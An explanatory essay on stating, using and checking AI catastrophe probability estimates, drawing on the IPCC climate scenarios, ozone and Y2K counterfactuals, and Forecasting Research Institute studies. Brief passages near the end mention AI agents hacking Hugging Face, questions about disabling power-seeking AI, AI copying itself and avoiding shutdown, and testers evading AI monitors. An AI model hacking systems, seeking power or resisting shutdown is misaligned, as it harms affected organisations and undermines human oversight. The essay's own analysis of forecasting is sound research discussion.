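When a forecast influences events, a forecaster may have more than one honest number to choose from. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a newspaper that predicts the chance of a bank run, and whose readers use the prediction to decide whether to withdraw their money. Under their formula, a forecast of 10%, 60% or 90% would be correct once published, so the newspaper could choose 10% to protect the bank without misleading anyone. Similarly, if more than one p(doom) would be correct once published, a forecaster could honestly choose the lowest.

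The harder choice for a forecaster is whether to publish a figure she doesn't believe. Suppose governments will act only if she puts the risk at 60% or more, and that their action would cut it from 50% to 10%. If she honestly publishes 50%, governments won't act and the risk will stay at 50%, as she said. Publishing 60% would be false but might prevent a catastrophe, so anyone who cares mainly about outcomes will be tempted to do it.

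However, she would need to know the threshold and how people would react. The AI Impacts poll suggests that she could easily misjudge them, since the 5% figure may have lowered people's estimates. If she exaggerated a figure to encourage regulation, it might lead to racing instead.

Exaggeration would also make later warnings less useful. If officials learn that researchers inflate their figures by a fifth, they will read a published 60% as 50%. Officials then won't act when a researcher really does believe the risk is 60%. Exaggerated figures would also mislead donors who are deciding between AI safety and preventing pandemics, and colleagues who adjust their own estimates towards the published ones.

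She can influence governments better by publishing her honest estimate of 50%, explaining that action would reduce the risk to 10%, and arguing that 60% is far too high a threshold for acting. That gives officials a reason to change their policy, and they can check her reasoning first.

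## How can a risk figure be stated so that it can be used and checked?

An official who hears that the risk is 50% unless governments act, and 10% if they do, can see how much acting would reduce it. Someone deciding how much to save for retirement can't change the risk by saving, so she should use her overall estimate, which includes how likely governments are to act. If she puts the chance of an AI catastrophe before she retires at 20%, that leaves an 80% chance that one won't have ruined her plans. Timing matters too, since a risk that falls mostly in the next five years gives her more reason to spend money now than the same risk spread over thirty.

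### Which figure suits which decision

A government deciding whether to act needs to know the risk if it acts and the risk if it doesn't, so that it can weigh the difference against the drawbacks of acting. Comparing a single figure with a threshold can mislead. *Safety Takes a Back Seat* reports that 61% of national security professionals surveyed about AI by the Institute for Security and Technology thought the probability of an AI catastrophe had reached the threshold they would set for continuing to push for US leadership. They may be right to worry, but their answer doesn't show how much risk would remain if the US stopped pushing. If stopping would reduce the risk from 20% to only 19% because other countries carried on, giving up the lead would achieve little, but the case for giving it up would be much stronger if the risk would fall to 5%.

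A funder or researcher needs the marginal effect of her own money or work.

Suppose Anna and Ben both put the risk of AI catastrophe at 20%. They agree that a proposed law to slow AI development has an even chance of passing, but disagree about what it would do.

| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Risk without the law | 35% | 21% |
| Risk with the law | 5% | 19% |
| Headline figure | 20% | 20% |
| Reduction if the law passes instead of failing | 30 points | 2 points |
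| Reduction from a $10 million campaign that makes the law one percentage point likelier | 0.3 points | 0.02 points |
| Reduction from $10 million of safety research | 0.1 points | 0.1 points |

Suppose Anna and Ben both think the law's harms, such as delayed medical advances, would be as bad as five extra points of risk. If they were legislators, Anna should vote for the law and Ben should vote against it. If they were donors with $10 million, Anna should fund the campaign and Ben should fund the research. They can rely on the figure they share only when planning their own retirements.

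The first two rows have to give the risk if someone makes the law pass or fail, which may differ from the risk after learning that it passed or failed.

### Seven things to state

A listener can use a risk figure for most purposes if its author states seven things:

- the event;
- the period;
- whether the figure assumes that AGI arrives;
- the author's timelines;
- the safety effort she expects or assumes;
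- the coordination she expects or assumes;
- the date on which she gave the figure.

If an author leaves out the period, nobody else can supply it. Globaia's *Scenarios · takeoff · p(doom)* converts estimates into yearly risks, to set them beside dangers such as dam failures. It can't convert AI researchers' survey answer of 10%, because the survey set no date. To spread a total risk p evenly over n years, the yearly risk has to be

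1 − (1 − p)^(1/n).

A 10% risk is about 1.05% a year if spread evenly over ten years, but 0.14% a year if spread over the 74 years from 2026 to 2100.

The period a risk figure covers can also make people seem to disagree more than they do. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024), even some sceptics think there is a real chance of an AI catastrophe within the next 1,000 years. So someone who puts the risk at 1% by 2100 may share much of the worry of someone who puts it at 20%, but expect the danger to come much later.

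Safety effort is harder to describe than a date because it has no natural unit. An author could name one of the four baselines, such as commercial self-interest, or describe a particular plan. The notes in *Existential risk from AI survey results* give an example for the top of the scale, in which humanity puts "a major civilizational effort" into technical research. If a risk remained even then, more research could not remove it.

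In his July 2026 interview, Daniel Kokotajlo put the risk at roughly 15% under Plan A and thought disaster was more likely than not under current conditions. These two estimates come close to what a government needs. The table fills in the seven items from Rodriguez and Cox's summary and extracts.

| | Under Plan A: about 15% | Under current conditions: over 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Event | "Total catastrophe", not defined | AI systems turn on people, or people lose control of them |
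| Period | Not stated | Not stated |
| Is AGI assumed? | Yes, as part of the plan | Apparently, but not stated |
| Timelines | AI at the level of top experts in the mid-2030s, superintelligence around 2040 | Median of the end of 2028 for full automation of AI research and development |
| Safety effort | About a decade, with AI systems doing much of the research | Whatever companies manage in a race, not specified |
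| Coordination | A verified deal between the US and China | A race |
| Date given | 27–28 July 2026 | 27–28 July 2026 |

Kokotajlo describes the conditions well, much better than most people do. The main gaps are in the first two rows. "Total catastrophe" might include a permanent dictatorship, which he also fears, but "AI systems turning on people" would not. The two figures may therefore cover different outcomes, so a government can't subtract one from the other to find how much Plan A would reduce the risk. He also didn't say how well the plan would be carried out in the futures covered by the 15%, although he thought people would probably solve alignment only "if we do Plan A really well".

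If we ignore the difference between the events and suppose that Plan A and the current race are the only possibilities, we can put a lower limit on his overall figure. He and his colleagues gave Plan A a 5–20% chance. At 20%, the total is more than

0.2 × 15% + 0.8 × 50% = 43%.

The date of the estimate also matters. By 3 August, when he spoke to Lawfare, Kokotajlo had changed his odds of Plan A being adopted, so anyone repeating this calculation would need to know whether 5–20% was his old range or his new one.

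Few people will list all seven items in an interview, but they can still state the event, the period and the most important condition: "As of October 2026, I think there is a 20% chance of AI takeover by 2045, assuming a serious safety effort but no international slowdown." They can give the remaining items in writing.

### What climate scientists do

Climate scientists face a similar problem, because future warming depends on what governments and companies do about it. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, gives a separate estimate for each of five emissions scenarios in its 2021 report on the physical science, instead of one headline forecast. The table shows the expected warming by 2081–2100, compared with 1850–1900.

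| Emissions | Best estimate | Very likely range |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | 1.4°C | 1.0–1.8°C |
| Low | 1.8°C | 1.3–2.4°C |
| Intermediate | 2.7°C | 2.1–3.5°C |
| High | 3.6°C | 2.8–4.6°C |
| Very high | 4.4°C | 3.3–5.7°C |

When the IPCC calls an outcome "very likely" under an emissions scenario, it means the outcome has a probability of at least 90% if the world follows that scenario. The IPCC doesn't assign probabilities to the scenarios themselves, though it commented in its 2021 report that recent changes in the energy sector had made very high emissions look unlikely.

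A minister can see from the table that moving from intermediate to low emissions would avoid about 0.9°C of warming. An election or a new treaty doesn't make any row out of date. The scientists also don't have to predict how governments will respond to their report, so they avoid much of the circularity of a published p(doom).

But an engineer deciding how high to build a sea wall has to prepare for whatever happens, and can't do that from five separate rows. The climate scientist Stephen Schneider argued in *Nature* in 2001 that if experts wouldn't say how likely each scenario was, readers would guess for themselves with less knowledge. Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the scenarios then in use, replied that emissions depend on human choices, and that scientists can't give those probabilities as they can for a physical system.

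Schneider's worry proved reasonable. Many later studies and news reports treated a very high emissions scenario as "business as usual". In 2020 Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters objected, also in *Nature*, that this scenario had become increasingly implausible. A reader who mistakes the worst scenario in a table for the default will overestimate the danger even if every number in the table is right.

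Eli Lifland's estimates for the plans in AI 2040 resemble the IPCC's table, with a takeover risk for each level of coordination. He and his coauthors also published the probability they gave each plan, the kind of figure Schneider wanted. Readers who disagree about the politics can substitute their own probabilities and keep his risk estimates.

The comparison with climate scenarios fails within each row, because climate scientists can test their models against more than a century of measurements, while AI researchers have only judgement to go on. For Plan C alone, the authors' estimates differed by about 50 points, more than the gap between Lifland's own estimates for the best and worst plans. Separating the scenarios won't make such estimates reliable, but it shows that these authors disagree about much more than politics.

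### Why the headline is hard to score

One outcome says little about a probability. Suppose one researcher puts the risk of catastrophe by 2045 at 5%, another puts it at 50%, and we start out thinking that either is equally likely to be right. If 2045 passes without a catastrophe, the chance that the first was right rises only to

0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.50) = 65.5%.

A catastrophe would be much stronger evidence, raising the chance that the second researcher is right to 91%. But if the catastrophe were human extinction, nobody would be alive to make that calculation.

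This assumes that each figure already allowed for how people would respond. If the second researcher had meant 50% without new laws, and governments then passed them, we would learn even less about her estimate from the absence of a catastrophe, because the danger might never have been real or the laws might have worked. Someone would have to estimate what would have happened without the laws.

Scientists have estimated fairly convincingly what would have happened to the ozone layer without regulation. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would damage the layer, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. Governments agreed to limit CFCs in the Montreal Protocol of 1987. In *What would have happened to the ozone layer if chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had not been regulated?* (2009), Paul Newman and colleagues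 simulated a world without these limits, in which CFC production grew by 3% a year. By 2060, summer sunlight at northern mid-latitudes in that world was more than twice as strong at burning skin, and by 2065 the world had lost 67% of its ozone compared with 1980.

Researchers can trust much of this simulation because they have measured the chemical reactions in laboratories and watched the ozone hole over Antarctica. The 3% growth is less certain because, even without a treaty, some companies might have switched to other chemicals and some customers might have boycotted CFCs, as many Americans did with spray cans in the 1970s. Slower growth would have delayed the damage, but CFCs would still have destroyed ozone.

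The Year 2000 problem is harder to judge. Many computer programs stored years as two digits, so they might have read 2000 as 1900. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little went badly wrong on 1 January 2000. The economist John Quiggin argued in *The Y2K Scare* (2005) that much of the money was wasted, partly because countries and organisations that had done little to prepare also had few problems.

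Defenders of the work reply that those countries often relied less on computers and benefited from software that companies elsewhere had already fixed. Some of the faults were real. A computer in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and about 150 of them received wrong results from a screening test for Down's syndrome. Programmers could also test an unrepaired program by setting a computer's clock forward. Such a test could show whether that program would have failed, but not whether thousands of small failures would have added up to a disaster.

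If the world gets through the arrival of AGI safely, people will probably argue about whether the precautions were necessary, as they did after the Year 2000 bug. Developers can compare an AI system before and after safety training, much as programmers tested repaired and unrepaired software. But nobody can model AI development as reliably as chemists can model ozone depletion, so people could go on disagreeing about whether systems without safety training would have taken over. Researchers could narrow the disagreement by writing down now what they expect to happen with and without particular measures, which would at least make it harder for them to change their story later.

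### Checking the steps on the way

Forecasters can also be scored on events that come sooner. Kokotajlo's group predicted in AI 2027 that the length of coding tasks AI can complete would grow faster than exponentially. According to Rodriguez and Cox, this appears to be coming true, though the tests that would show it have become too easy for the latest models. This is some evidence for Kokotajlo's timelines but much weaker evidence for his view of takeover, since AI could advance as fast as he expects and still be easy to align.

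The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to make better forecasts, has looked for events that would reveal more about the risk. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed three superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events) and 21 experts on AI and existential risk for about an hour each.

1. The interviewee estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction before 2100, which the researchers defined as fewer than 5,000 people surviving at some point, with AI as a proximate cause.
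2. The interviewee named earlier events that were reasonably likely, usually at least 10%, and that would change this estimate considerably.
3. For each event, the interviewee gave a new estimate on the assumption that it had happened.

The researchers turned the suggestions into 75 precisely worded questions. They then asked eight superforecasters how likely each event was, and how their extinction estimates would change if it did or didn't happen. A question scores well if the forecaster expects the answer to change her estimate a lot, so the event must be plausible and bear strongly on extinction risk.

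**Example.** A forecaster puts the risk at 20%. She thinks a certain warning sign has a 25% chance of appearing by 2030. She would raise her estimate to 50% if it did and lower it to 10% if it didn't. The average size of the change she expects is

0.25 × 30 + 0.75 × 10 = 15 points.

Another sign would raise her estimate to 90%, but she gives it only a one-in-a-thousand chance of appearing. Her estimate would then change by about 0.14 percentage points on average, so the question is hardly worth asking.

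She can check today whether these numbers are consistent with each other, although consistent numbers can still all be wrong. Her two future estimates, weighted by their chances, must average to her present one: 0.25 × 50% + 0.75 × 10% = 20%. If she had said she would stay at 20% without the sign, the average would be 27.5%, and she would have to change at least one of her numbers.

McCaslin and colleagues measured each question by the share of the superforecasters' uncertainty about extinction that its answer was expected to remove. For comparison, they used popular AI questions from two forecasting websites.

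| Question | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|
| Does AI cause large-scale deaths by 2050, with an ineffectual response? | 6.34% |
| Do AI systems seriously restrict a sizeable part of a country's population by 2030? | 3.55% |
| Do developers have to disable a power-seeking AI by 2050? | 1.59% |
| Best of the popular questions: does "superalignment" succeed? | 0.28% |

An AI system would count under the second question if, for example, it froze the assets of at least 1% of a country's people for over a year, or kept at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. Among questions due to be answered by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones.

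That comparison rests on only eight forecasters, who were fairly sceptical about AI risk and made many of their estimates in a minute or less. The websites had also not chosen their questions for this purpose. The small size of even the best scores seems most important. The superforecasters expected the most informative question to remove only about a sixteenth of their uncertainty, and its answer would not be known until 2050.

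A precise question can also be hard to settle. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and hacking is one of the behaviours that the question about power-seeking AI covers. But a case counts only if it passes a cost threshold of $5 million and the developers try to disable or destroy the AI. Two forecasters could agree about everything that happened and still disagree about whether it counts.

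The researchers also didn't require that the events cause the change in risk, so a government can't use the answers to work out how much preventing one of them would lower the risk.

### Why the two sides expect different evidence

In another FRI project, 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics spent eight weeks in 2023 trying to find out why they disagreed. The median estimate of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20% in the worried group and rose from 0.1% to 0.12% among the sceptics. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025) presents the project as a study of the limits of this kind of collaboration.

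In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, both groups said what would change their minds. The worried group cared most about alignment and research on it, while the sceptics cared most about lethal technologies and demonstrations of harmful AI. Theoretical arguments rarely persuaded the sceptics, who said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would. One question that mattered to both groups was whether an independent evaluator would find by 2030 that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. If years of progress passed without such a finding, the worried group would worry less.

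FRI could test these promises by asking the same 22 people again after the Hugging Face attack. If the sceptics hadn't changed their estimates, they might have good reasons, such as thinking that the agents were only trying to do well on a test. But if they also dismissed every later incident, we should doubt that demonstrations would ever change their minds. The same doubt would apply to the worried group if its estimates stayed high through years of successful alignment work.

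People who don't have eight weeks can start from someone else's forecast. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests keeping the forecast's structure and filling in your own probabilities, as Carlsmith invited his readers to do. If changing one number accounts for most of the gap between two people's totals, they know to argue about that number. If their totals still differ after they agree on every number in the structure, one of them is counting a danger that the structure leaves out.

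### Questions that may never count

Conditional estimates are also hard to check because the condition may never come true. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) lets the public make two forecasts on FRI's extinction question for each of four warning signs, one if the sign appears and one if it doesn't. Once it is known whether the sign appeared, the website can void the forecast whose condition failed, and forecasters then never learn how accurate it was.

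Kokotajlo's estimate for Plan A will probably never be checked, since he and his colleagues think the plan is unlikely to happen. Estimates like this are often the ones that matter most to a government deciding whether to try something new, because it has to decide before anyone has tried it.

*Improving judgments of existential risk* recommends reciprocal scoring, in which top forecasters try to predict one another's judgements, so that they can be scored without waiting to see what happens. Researchers could use this method for Plan A now. A forecaster who expects the others to think carefully has a reason to do the same. But if they all share a mistaken belief about alignment, they will score well by repeating it.

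If the US and China signed a deal in 2029, observers could start checking the steps that Kokotajlo's 15% estimate depends on, including whether both countries kept to the pauses and whether human testers could still get past the AI systems meant to monitor other AI. He could say in advance how much each result would change his estimate. Survival would barely test the figure itself, because it has an 85% chance if he is right and a 95% chance if the true risk is only 5%.
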